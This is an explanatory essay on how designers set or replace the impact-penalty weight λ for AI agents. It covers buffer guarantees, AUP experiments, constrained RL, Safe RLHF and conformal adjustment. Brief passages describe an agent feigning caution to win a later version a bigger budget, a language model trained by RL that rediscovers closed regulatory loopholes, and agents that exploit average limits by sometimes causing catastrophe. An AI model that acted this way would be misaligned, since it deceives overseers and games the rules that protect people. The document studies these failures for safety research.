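Armstrong and Levinstein themselves respond by leaving the intended effect out of the penalty. They think people can describe the good effect they want much more clearly than all the bad effects they fear. In one of their examples, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The owners announce success only if the chosen stock outperforms all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance without the AI. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement, so the AI can pick the winning stock without a penalty, but it still has a reason to keep everything else as it would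 have been after a lucky random pick.

Exempting the news of the robot's activity in this way would remove the extra 50 units and restore the safe range, but an exemption only helps with effects the designer can name in advance. A related version exempts whatever message the AI sends, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself could then be very dangerous.

### A guarantee against sudden jumps

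In 2020 Turner showed that a designer can rule out a sudden jump to catastrophe by knowing a few facts about the available plans. A plan counts as *reasonable* here if it does the job well enough for the designer's purposes. As λ falls, there is some value, λ_r, by which the agent is sure to have found a reasonable plan. There is also some value, λ_c, above which it is sure not to choose a catastrophe. Turner calls the range between them *α-buffered* if

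λ_r / λ_c ≥ 1 + α

With a 1-buffer, for example, λ can fall to half of λ_r before a catastrophe is possible. Turner defines the buffer in terms of R, which is 1/λ, but the ratio is the same.

To estimate the buffer, Turner puts task reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives this simplified criterion:

(impact of smallest catastrophe) / (impact of largest reasonable plan) ≥ (1 + α) / (u_best − u_worst)

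Here u_best and u_worst are the task rewards of the best and worst reasonable plans. The largest reasonable plan is the one with the most impact, excluding any plan if another earns more reward with the same or less impact.

Two comparisons explain why this works. The first is between a catastrophe and doing nothing. Task reward is still capped at 1, so a catastrophe with an impact of at least I_c scores lower than doing nothing whenever λ is above 1/I_c.

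The second comparison is between the best reasonable plan and any plan that earns too little to count as reasonable. The best reasonable plan earns at least u_best − u_worst more. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most I_r, the best one also adds at most I_r of impact. The agent therefore prefers it whenever λ is below (u_best − u_worst)/I_r. Between these two values of λ, the agent will choose neither a catastrophic plan nor a useless one. The criterion requires the second value to be at least (1 + α) times the first.

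In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in task reward. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, a reasonable plan is sure to win once λ is below 0.3, and no catastrophe can win while λ is above 0.1. The ratio of these two thresholds is 3, which guarantees a 2-buffer. A designer who starts above 0.3 and halves λ each time can't skip over the range between 0.1 and 0.3.

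A refined version of the criterion compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan rather than with inaction. If the worst reasonable plan earns 0.4, a catastrophe can earn at most 0.6 more, and it has at least 9 more units of impact. No catastrophe can then score higher than that plan while λ is above 0.6/9, or about 0.067, and the ratio rises from 3 to 4.5. Turner calls this a 4.5-buffer, although by the definition above it is a 3.5-buffer. He adds that even a 2-buffer is probably more than anyone needs.

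### What the designer must know beforehand

The guarantee needs four numbers: a lower bound on the impact of catastrophes, an upper bound on the impact of reasonable plans, and the task rewards of the best and worst reasonable plans. The designer doesn't have to list every plan or know how much task reward a catastrophe might earn, beyond the overall maximum of 1. Turner admits that people will still have to estimate the impact ratio informally, but thinks this is better than a vague feeling that the penalty is probably severe enough, because the ratio is at least the right thing to think about.

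The lower bound on catastrophes is the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because it has to hold for every catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. If a single one had only 3 times the impact of a reasonable plan, the ratio in Turner's example would be 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and the guarantee would no longer hold. News of the robot's activity similarly reduced the ratio of the catastrophe's impact to the careful route's from 43 to about 1.8. The theorem therefore answers the worry about large steps only if the impact measure already assigns catastrophes far more impact than ordinary plans. Measuring impact by displaced mass would not meet this condition, since killing everyone might then count as trivial.

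The size of the guaranteed buffer also depends on what the designer counts as reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot's careful route earns 8/30. If the designer accepts any plan that earns at least 2/30, the difference between best and worst is 0.2, and the guaranteed ratio is 43 × 0.2 = 8.6. If the minimum is 5/30, the ratio falls to 4.3. If the minimum is 7.5/30, it is about 0.7, which guarantees nothing. The true ratio is 16 in all three cases, because the robot and its plans are the same.

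A team can prove that its system has a buffer and still not know which λ to start with. In an exercise by Turner, a team has proved that its system has a 1-buffer and plans to begin with R = 1, which also means λ = 1. This could be unsafe because the buffer is only a ratio and doesn't determine which values of λ are strict. If the team measured impact in units 100 times larger, the reasonable plans in the earlier example would have an impact of at most 0.01 and the catastrophes at least 0.1. The safe range would then run from λ = 30 down to λ = 10, and at λ = 1 the agent might choose a catastrophe on its first run.

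Turner proposes starting R at the impact of making one paperclip, the unit used in the earlier version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), and increasing it by that amount each time. Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1,000 paperclips, catastrophes have at least 10,000, and the difference in task reward is again 0.3. The agent is sure to be useful once R reaches about 3,333 paperclips, and no catastrophe can score highest until R reaches 10,000. Adding one paperclip at a time could not skip this range, but it might take more than 3,000 trials. Doubling R instead would bring it into the range, at 4,096 paperclips, after 12 steps.

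### The temptation to keep going

Before working out the buffer, Turner suggested in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that designers start with a small impact budget, N, and raise it. A small N limits the damage if the impact measure has a flaw that a capable agent could exploit. But nobody knows which new plans the next increase will allow until they try it, so Turner advises stopping as soon as the system is usefully intelligent.

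A small budget might also protect against deception. An agent with harmful goals could pretend to be cautious, but it could do little harm with a small budget. It might still behave well just so that people would give a later version a larger budget. Turner expects AUP to discourage this, because helping a later version have a large impact would add to the agent's own penalty. Turner argues for this informally in the post and doesn't test it.

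Turner accepted another researcher's objection that the scheme is "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". He still preferred it to a method with no adjustable budget, under which nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would tolerate. He knew of no value-free way to set the level automatically.

The four plans show why it is a problem to keep lowering λ in pursuit of task reward. The robot takes the careful route at λ = 7, and lowering λ to 5, 3 or 2 changes nothing. At λ = 0.9 its task reward rises from 8 to 10, but it breaks a vase. At λ = 0.45 the reward rises to 30, but the result is a catastrophe. A manager who looked only at task reward would think that no change had made things worse and that the catastrophe was the best result so far.

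Competition adds to this pressure. Turner and colleagues, writing about their later AUP experiments, warn that when the penalty lowers performance on the main task, developers may cut corners on safety to get ahead of rivals.

### Changing λ in small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested a range of values of λ in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could do a simple job with or without causing a particular side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Each agent had 30 random auxiliary goals by default and trained for 6,000 episodes, acting randomly for the first 4,000. The researchers counted how often the trained agents finished the job and how often they caused the side effect.

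At the default λ of 0.67, the version of AUP that compares one action with one no-op passed every test except the off-switch test. In the crate world, side effects began to return when λ was small. When λ was above 1, agents stopped finishing their jobs because finishing earned them only 1 − λ, which is negative. Turner and colleagues concluded that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

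This is encouraging, but a wide safe range is to be expected in worlds like these. Finishing the job earns 1, and with a discount factor of 0.996, a two-step detour reduces that by only about 0.008. If the shortcut added 0.1 to the scaled penalty (an invented figure), the agent would avoid it at any λ above about 0.08 and would keep finishing the job until λ was close to 1. The highest safe λ would then be about 12 times the lowest. The range would be much narrower if the detour reduced the task reward by half instead of by less than 1 percent.

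The 2-point deduction for a side effect, mentioned earlier, was part of a performance score that the agent never saw. Doing the job earned 1 point, so doing it with the side effect scored −1, which is worse than doing nothing. The experimenters chose this exchange rate between task reward and harm themselves, and they used it to judge the agent without including it in the agent's objective.

The size of the deduction for the side effect could change which value of λ scores best. For example, the agent might always finish at one setting but cause the side effect in 40 percent of trials, while at a stricter setting it might finish safely half the time and otherwise do nothing. With a deduction of 2, the first setting averages 0.2 and the second 0.5. With a deduction of 1, the first averages 0.6 and the second still averages 0.5. Using the score to choose between them would therefore mean choosing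 λ according to how bad the experimenters thought the side effect was.

Krakovna and colleagues used a hidden score to choose λ in this way when they tested relative reachability and other penalties. In the crate world, reaching the goal earned 50 and each move cost 1, so the job was again worth far more than the steps saved by the shortcut. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, compared the eight values of λ on the last 100, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They report performance only at the best value for each penalty, not how quickly it falls at higher or lower values.

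Each value tested was about three times the one before, so a range with a 2-buffer, such as 0.32 to 0.96, would fit entirely between two of them. The search also included very low values, at which a badly behaved agent would do whatever damage it could. This does no real harm in a simulation, but a designer searching in the real world would have to start with a strict penalty and stop relaxing it before the agent became harmful.

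### Changing λ in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues ran their later experiments in SafeLife, the set of larger test worlds based on the Game of Life. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The worlds also contain green cell patterns, which the task reward ignores. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

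They tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 on one of the easier jobs. For each value, they trained five agents on each of three sets of levels. At 0.1, their default, the agent earned 98 percent as much task reward as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half the side effects. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and as λ rose further, it stopped moving altogether. These values aren't comparable with the 0.67 from the grid worlds, because the SafeLife version scales the penalty differently.

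The lowest final value in the sweep was also the default, so the sweep doesn't show how far λ could fall before the benefit disappeared. The agent became useless at some value between 0.5 and 5. Raising λ by at most fiftyfold, and possibly much less, therefore took the agent from a good result to complete inaction.

In a separate comparison, the agent did three other jobs using settings tuned on that same easy one. The table compares the results at λ = 0.1 with those of an agent trained by the same method without a penalty.

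| Job | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells (the job used for tuning) | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create gray cells with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

With the same λ, the penalty removed from a quarter to nearly three-quarters of the side effects, depending on the task. It also reduced task reward in one of the four tasks. A designer who had seen only the first row would have expected a much larger reduction in side effects than the penalty achieved when the agent was removing red cells. The penalty sometimes improved task reward, which would be impossible if the agent already maximized its reward perfectly. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped the agent learn.

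During training, the researchers moved λ in the opposite direction from the one Armstrong and Levinstein describe, starting it at 0.001 and raising it steadily to its final value. They did this because an agent that faces a severe penalty before it has learned its job settles into doing nothing. If it learns the job first, it can then look for ways to do it with fewer side effects.

This makes strict-to-lax tuning difficult for agents that learn by trial and error. A designer could train a new agent for each final value of λ, starting with the strictest, but each agent would still spend its early training under a weak penalty. The researchers acknowledge that AUP agents can make damaging mistakes while they learn. The early training would have to happen in a simulation or another setting where mistakes don't matter.

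### A test with a language model

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, varied a similar weight while training a language model. They built 72 simulated settings, each with written regulations and a rubric for scoring outcomes, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to propose high-scoring strategies. For some settings, they used real regulations but removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. They didn't tell the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered about 61 percent of those the amendments had closed.

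The researchers then multiplied the negative terms in the rubric by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20. Larger weights slowed the model's search for loopholes but did not stop it. In the grid worlds and SafeLife, by contrast, a high enough λ stopped the agent from doing anything.

The training design may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues reward each valid strategy according to its rank within its batch, so some strategy ranks highest however heavy the weight is. An impact penalty, by contrast, compares each plan with doing nothing, which always has a penalty of zero under the stepwise baseline. The rubric's negative terms also cover only particular bad outcomes in each setting, so a heavier weight can't discourage a harm the rubric leaves out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about general impact penalties, but it shows that increasing the weight on harm may not be enough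 to make a model safe.

### Deciding when to stop

Anyone who lowers λ in steps needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest would be to stop as soon as the agent does anything. The designer could apply this rule without judging side effects, but it can stop at a bad plan. Suppose the robot could nudge the box by a centimeter, earning 0.1 with an impact of 0.01. That plan becomes best as soon as λ falls below 10, so the designer would stop with a robot that nudges boxes. In the example with 50 extra units of impact, the designer would stop when the catastrophic plan became best.

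So the designer has to decide how much task reward is enough. If 8 is enough, the designer can stop lowering λ at 7, and the vase is safe. If the task requires 10, λ has to fall below 1, and the robot breaks the vase. Deciding how much reward is enough therefore also determines how much damage the designer will accept.

Deciding that the agent is not yet harmful is also a judgment, because someone has to choose what to look for. The grid worlds each tested for one side effect, and the SafeLife score counted only green cells. An agent could do well on either measure while damaging something nobody was checking. An observer who notices a change must also decide whether it matters. In the bucket example, kicking the water into the pool looks the same whether or not the water is precious to someone.

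Good behavior at a given λ also depends on the situations the agent has met so far. *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* discusses this problem for related cautious agents, such as one that picks at random from its best few options. The post finds no principled way to set their level of caution. The extremes are easy to understand, but a moderate setting might work well in one world and be disastrous in another, and the designer may not know which world the agent is in. In one example, an AI unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. The AI should leave the button alone if it launches them, but press it if it cancels a launch.

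## Replacing the coefficient with a limit or a strict priority

A designer who can't find a good value of λ can instead state how much impact is acceptable and let the agent earn as much task reward as it can within that limit. If r is a plan's task reward, I is its impact and L is the limit, the agent has to

maximize r, subject to I ≤ L

With L = 1, the robot that moves the box takes the careful route, which earns 8 with an impact of 1. With L = 3, it takes the shortcut, which earns 10 but breaks the vase. The catastrophe has an impact of 43, so neither limit allows it.

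A limit doesn't depend on the units of task reward, so if the designer doubles every reward, the robot makes the same choices under any limit. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.8, doubling the rewards made the robot switch from breaking the vase to causing the catastrophe.

### The coefficient that a limit implies

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn it back into a penalty. The agent maximizes

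r − λ(I − L)

where λ is now called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The term λL is the same for every plan, so at any fixed λ the agent ranks plans just as it would with an ordinary impact penalty. But here the designer chooses L, and the solution method searches for the λ at which the agent's best plan just meets the limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that a fixed λ can likewise represent the multiplier on a constraint that nobody wrote down.

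Suppose a robot can vary its impact I continuously, and additional impact earns task reward at a rate of 12 − I per unit. If its impact is limited to 4, the robot stops there, although more impact would still earn 8 per unit. The limit's Lagrange multiplier is therefore 8, and a robot with no limit and a fixed penalty weight λ of 8 would also stop at 4.

If better tools raise the rate to 14 − I, the robot with the limit keeps its impact at 4, and its multiplier rises to 10. The robot with λ = 8 increases its impact to 6. A limit holds impact steady and lets the exchange rate change, while a coefficient does the opposite.

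Every plan that is best at some λ is also best under a limit equal to its own impact, because any plan within that limit that earned more reward would also have scored higher at that λ. The converse needs an extra condition. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the right λ recovers the best plan under a given limit if the problem is convex, which here means roughly that each additional unit of impact adds no more reward than the one before. They add that deep learning problems are rarely convex and that designers rarely know the right λ.

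### A plan that no coefficient selects

Suppose the box-moving robot has a fifth plan, squeezing past the vase and scraping the wall, which earns 8.5 with an impact of 2. The break-even coefficient between this plan and the careful route is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the robot prefers the fifth plan to the careful route only when λ is below 0.5. Against the shortcut, the break-even coefficient is 1.5/1 = 1.5, so the robot prefers the fifth plan to the shortcut only when λ is above 1.5. No λ meets both conditions, so the robot never chooses the fifth plan under any coefficient. With an impact limit of 2, the robot does choose it, because the limit rules out the shortcut and the fifth plan earns more than the careful route.

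Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no value of λ makes the agent choose an intermediate option. The agent picks an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, its reward is 1 − cos x, and its impact is sin x. At 30 degrees it has half the maximum impact but only 13 percent of the maximum reward. If λ is above 1, the agent does nothing (x = 0), and if λ is below 1, it picks 90 degrees. With a limit of 0.5 on impact, it picks 30 degrees, and other limits between 0 and 1 produce the other intermediate angles.

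Slowly raising a limit can also reveal some warning signs that lowering λ would miss. In an earlier example, the robot skipped a plan that earned 20 with an impact of 25 as λ fell. With a limit, the designer would see the robot adopt that plan when the limit reached 25, well before the catastrophe became available at 43.

But a limit gives the agent no reason to use less impact than it allows. With a limit of 2, the robot would scrape the wall even if doing so earned only 8.001 rather than 8.5. With a coefficient, it would weigh that tiny gain against the extra impact and prefer the careful route at any λ above 0.001.

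### Very large rewards

If the catastrophe earned 1,000 instead of 30, it would beat doing nothing at any λ below 1,000/43, or about 23.3. The careful route beats doing nothing only when λ is below 8, so the robot would never take it. As λ fell, the robot would switch directly from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe.

Any limit below 43 excludes the catastrophe, whether its reward is 30, 1,000 or a billion. This is the advantage of the fixed constraint that Donald Hobson proposed.

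A limit applies regardless of reward, which can also do harm. Suppose the box contains medicine that a patient needs urgently, and the designer has set the reward for the shortcut at 1,000 to reflect this. With a limit of 2.9, the robot scrapes along the wall and arrives late, because breaking the vase has an impact of 3. With λ = 4, it would take the shortcut, which scores 988. Reward can't be the basis for allowing the medicine and forbidding the catastrophe, since both have a reward of 1,000. A limit separates them only if it lies between their impacts, so the designer must anticipate how much impact an emergency might justify.

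### Limits on every run and limits on the average

So far the limit has applied to every plan the robot carries out. In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit usually applies to the average over many runs, and an agent that can choose randomly between plans may exploit this. With a limit of 5 on average impact, the box-moving robot does best by taking the shortcut 95 percent of the time and causing the catastrophe 5 percent of the time. Its average impact is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 43 = 5, and its average reward is 11 instead of 10.

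The robot's behavior under an average limit also depends on how much reward is available. If the catastrophe earned 1,000, the robot would cause it in about 4.7 percent of runs and do nothing in the rest, even with an average limit of 2. That would earn about 46.5 on average, compared with 8.5 for always scraping the wall.

A designer who wants every run to stay within the limit can penalize only the runs that exceed it. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) take this approach in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. Their agent tracks its accumulated cost and loses λ times that total only if the total exceeds the limit. They prove that an infinite λ makes this penalty equivalent to a limit on every run.

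A finite λ is enough if the designer will tolerate a small probability α of exceeding the limit. Jiang and colleagues show that it suffices for λ to be at least

(best reward with no limit − best reward within the limit) / (α × limit)

For the robot with a limit of 2 and α = 0.01, the formula gives (30 − 8.5)/0.02 = 1,075. If the catastrophe earned 1,000, the result would be 49,575. These values are more than sufficient, but they show that choosing a finite penalty for breaking a limit still depends on the size of the reward.

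### Choosing outcomes instead of trade-offs

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constraints as the standard way to tell a learning agent what is unsafe. They argued that engineers make systems safe by keeping them away from hazards, and that limits express this naturally. With a penalty, the designer has to guess a coefficient and cannot check before training that it will produce the desired level of safety. A fixed coefficient also does nothing to keep the agent within its limit while it is still learning.

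They also preferred limits because safety often has a saturation point. Once a robot is far enough from people, moving it further away doesn't make anyone meaningfully safer. A limit can mark that point, which a constant penalty per unit of risk can't do.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing the same work, illustrates the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and trips pay well enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

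Ramirez and colleagues make a similar case for deep learning in general and compare the two methods in an experiment. They trained a classifier that had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70 percent, and tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. An algorithm that adjusted the multiplier during training reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. Its accuracy at the target was 84 percent, compared with 74 percent for the nearest coefficient that met the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked.

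Another argument for a limit is accountability. A developer can weaken the requirement by lowering a coefficient, and the change looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that raising a stated limit changes the requirement. Anyone can also check whether the trained model meets the limit.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may work better than a limit for a soft preference or a proxy measure with no clear threshold. A general impact measure fits that description fairly well. People have some idea of what collision rate they would accept, but few could say how large a change in a robot's attainable utility should be forbidden. The case for limits is therefore stronger for specific harms than for impact in general.

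### Adjusting the multiplier during training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a harm limit to a language model. It built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained toward the ones they prefer. Ordinary RLHF can combine helpfulness and harmlessness in a single score, but Dai and colleagues asked people to judge them separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and people can record both judgments without deciding which matters more.

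From these judgments, the researchers trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. People labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the harm model learned to give safe answers negative scores and harmful ones positive scores. The researchers then trained the language model to maximize helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. Training alternated between updating the language model and updating λ, so that the penalty grew when harm exceeded the limit. After three rounds starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model, human evaluators judged the model both more helpful and less harmful.

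Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a harm score of zero or less. They found this too difficult to guarantee, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable margin. Safe answers have negative scores, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers that score −1 and one that scores 9 average zero, which would satisfy a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful.

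The method also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism and instead requires the trained model to stay within the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

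*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) returns to a fixed coefficient, λ, but applies it only to the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit. The paper shows that if rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the excess will be at most ε when λ is at least R_max/ε. For a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.1, a λ of 100 is enough. In practice, the paper uses a moderate λ without calculating this bound.

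Pandit and colleagues also dispute how Safe RLHF measures harm. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. People labeled this answer safe, but the Safe RLHF harm model gave it a harm score of 0.80 and classified it as unsafe, apparently because of the words it contained. A replacement model that Pandit and colleagues trained gave it 0.05. The same limit on harm would therefore permit different answers depending on which model measured it.

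### Adjusting λ after each loss

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, keep adjusting the agent's caution while it is in use. The designer defines a loss between 0 and 1 that people or sensors can observe after each decision, and chooses a target ε for the average loss. If a larger λ means more caution, the rule is

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − ε)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. With η = 1 and a target of 5 percent, λ rises by 0.95 after a loss of 1 and falls by 0.05 after a decision with no loss. Nineteen good decisions therefore cancel one bad one.

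Adding up the adjustments over T decisions shows why the average loss approaches the target:

average loss = ε + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If λ can't keep rising forever, the second term shrinks toward zero or below it as T grows. Lekeufack and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the agent is *eventually safe*. This means that if λ stays above some value for K decisions, the average loss over those decisions will be acceptably low. The average loss after T decisions is then at most

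ε + ((safe λ − initial λ)/η + K) / T

If λ starts at 0, the safe value is 10, and K and η are both 1, the guarantee is 16 percent after 100 decisions and 6.1 percent after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary controls the environment.

A test of the rule used recorded footage of a busy plaza, which a simulated robot had to cross without hitting anyone. The penalty for being close to people varied with λ. With no penalty, the robot crossed in 8.6 seconds but collided with someone. With λ fixed at a very cautious value, it never reached its goal. When the rule adjusted λ quickly enough, the robot crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds. With slower adjustments, it took 20 seconds and had a collision. The target was an average distance of two meters from the nearest person, and even the safe runs came within about 1.1 to 1.3 meters of someone.

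For an impact penalty, the assumption of eventual safety is reasonable if a high enough λ makes the agent do nothing and doing nothing is safe. It fails for the agent on the winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied this kind of adjustment to a penalty modeled on attainable utility preservation (AUP), and violation rates closely matched their targets.

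The rule replaces the search for λ with an understandable target, but it needs losses to learn from. Whenever the agent does better than its target, λ falls and the agent takes more risks. This may be acceptable when the losses are dropped parcels, but not when a single loss would be an irreversible catastrophe. The method also doesn't guarantee any level of task reward.

### Strict priority and slack

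A *strict priority* puts one goal ahead of another, so that no gain on the second can make up for any loss on the first. If avoiding impact has strict priority over task reward, the exchange rate is infinite. The box-moving robot then does nothing, since every other plan has some impact. Giving strict priority to minimizing the chance of harm causes the same problem. If every action has at least a tiny chance of causing harm, the agent will never accept any increase in that chance to do useful work.

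One solution is to give priority only to getting impact down to a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the robot picks the plan with the most task reward among those with an impact of 2 or less, just as it would with a limit. The two rules differ only if no plan meets the threshold. A limit then rules out every plan, while under a priority rule the robot can still choose the plan that comes closest.

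Another solution puts the task first but allows some *slack*, the amount of task reward the agent may sacrifice to reduce side effects. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) that learns a separate reward function penalizing negative side effects. The agent optimizes this function while staying close to the best achievable performance on the task.

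Suppose the box-moving robot applies this rule to its five plans, using impact in place of the learned penalty. The most it can earn is 30. With a slack of 3 it must earn at least 27, so it has to choose the catastrophic plan. With a slack of 20 it can take the shortcut, and with a slack of 22 it can take the careful route. A small slack is therefore safe only if the plan that earns the most isn't terrible. The table shows which settings lead the robot to take the careful route, depending on how much the catastrophic plan earns.

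| What the designer sets | Catastrophe earns 30 | Catastrophe earns 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, λ | Between 1 and 8 | No value works |
| Limit on the impact of each run | At least 1 but below 2 | At least 1 but below 2 |
| Slack in task reward | At least 22 but below 30 | At least 992 but below 1,000 |

Strict priority is more practical for a narrow requirement that the agent can meet while doing nearly all its work. Suppose a developer ranks human control above finishing a task, so that a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. The model could still finish most tasks, whereas a model that gives priority to avoiding all impact could finish none. But the developer would have to decide what counts as working around a rule.

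### Penalties that grow steeper

A designer can also use an exchange rate between reward and impact that changes as impact grows. Suppose the box-moving robot's penalty is 0.03 times the fourth power of its impact. The careful route scores 7.97, scraping the wall 8.02 and the shortcut 7.57, so the robot now scrapes the wall, which no ordinary coefficient could make it do. The penalty for the catastrophe is more than 100,000, so the robot would reject it even for a reward of 1,000. The higher the power, the more the penalty behaves like a limit. A high enough reward can still justify a small excess, which would help the robot with the medicine.

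In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested several formulas of this kind against a threshold with strict priority. They wanted to avoid thresholds partly because a designer may not be able to specify the right one in advance. In their most successful formula, gains count logarithmically and losses exponentially. For the box-moving robot, an impact of 1, 2 or 3 then subtracts 1.7, 6.4 or 19.1 from the score, and the robot takes the careful route.

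The experiments used four small grid worlds, including one in which a dropped bottle breaks and one in which the agent should close doors behind it. In each world, further runs multiplied either the task reward or the side-effect penalty by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. No formula was best in every case. The logarithmic and exponential formula performed well when the scale of the task reward changed, but less well when the scale of the penalty changed. By the end of training, all the agents performed about equally well, so they differed mainly in how many mistakes they made while learning.

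Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these formulas are very sensitive to scale. If the box-moving robot's designer recorded impact in units 100 times larger, the catastrophe would have an impact of 0.43 and a penalty of only 0.54, so the robot would choose it. Multiplying the whole penalty by 100 would not restore the original formula, because the exponential curve is nearly straight for such small numbers. The designer would have to rescale impact before applying the formula. Smith and colleagues also compared the agents using a score in which one unit of the side-effect measure was worth 10 to 50 units of task performance, depending on the world, a weighting they call arbitrary.

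### When a limit errs less than a rate

Economists have long compared two ways to control pollution, a tax on each ton and a limit on the total. A regulator that knew everything could achieve the same result either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator has to decide before knowing what compliance will cost. For an AI agent, the corresponding unknown is how much task reward each unit of impact will earn.

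The robot in the earlier example can vary its impact I continuously and earns 12 − I for the next unit. If the designer can measure harm in the same units as task reward, and the next unit of impact does 3I units of harm, the ideal impact is 3, where the reward and harm from the next unit are equal. The designer can achieve this with either a limit of 3 or a λ of 9. If the next unit does only I/3 units of harm, the ideal impact is 9, and the designer can use a limit of 9 or a λ of 3.

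After the designer makes this choice, better tools unexpectedly raise the reward for the next unit to 14 − I. The table compares what the robot then does with what would be best.

| Harm from the next unit | Best impact now | Impact with the fixed λ | Impact with the fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3I (rises steeply) | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| I/3 (rises slowly) | 10.5 | 11 | 9 |

When harm rises steeply, the coefficient loses 4.5 units of value compared with the best choice, and the limit loses 0.5. When harm rises slowly, the coefficient loses about 0.17 and the limit 1.5. Weitzman showed that, in general, for curves like these, the limit does better if the harm from each extra unit rises faster than the benefit from each extra unit falls, and the coefficient does better otherwise.

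If uncertainty about the overall level of harm is unrelated to uncertainty about reward, it gives no reason to prefer either a limit or an exchange rate. The agent can't observe the harm, so a mistaken estimate of it distorts both equally.

This supports a limit where a little more impact could cause a disaster, such as when the agent might damage the last working copy of something or harm a river so much that its fish can't survive. It supports a rate for scattered minor damage, since the hundredth scratched chair is about as bad as the first. Weitzman's comparison also assumes that the extra benefit is real. If a plan looks rewarding only because the task reward leaves something out, a limit has a further advantage, because the inflated reward doesn't let the agent exceed it.

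A designer could combine a coefficient for ordinary side effects with a limit set well above them. With λ = 0.4 alone, the box-moving robot chooses the catastrophe, but adding a limit of 20 makes it take the shortcut instead. The designer would still need λ above 1 to save the vase.

### Who chooses the limit

Ray and colleagues describe the limit as a number that a human selects. Their test environments measure how often a robot does something unsafe, but the designer decides how much is acceptable. They also consider the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, since a badly designed cost function can make an agent unsafe just as a badly designed reward can. They answer that designers can learn costs from human feedback, and that a rule such as not hitting people stays useful whatever the robot is building. That makes a good cost function easier to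 reuse, but people still have to supply the judgments it depends on.

For the box-moving robot, raising the limit from 2 to 3 means accepting a broken vase in return for 1.5 more units of task reward. To set a target loss rate, the designer has to decide how many failures are tolerable, and to set a slack, how much worse the job may go. The designer also has to define what the agent is limiting. A conformal rule with a 5 percent target treats a scratched chair and an injured person alike if both count as a loss of 1. Treating them differently requires giving them different losses, and the ratio between those losses is again an exchange rate between harms.

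## Reading the coefficient as doubt about the task reward

A designer could treat λ as a belief about the task reward rather than a judgment about how much side effects matter. In the paper that adapted attainable utility preservation (AUP) to reinforcement learning, Turner and colleagues remark that λ can loosely express how far the designer thinks the reward may be misspecified, meaning different from what people want. The more a designer suspects that the reward leaves out, the higher the λ they would choose. If λ expressed only this doubt, designers could settle its value with evidence about the reward.

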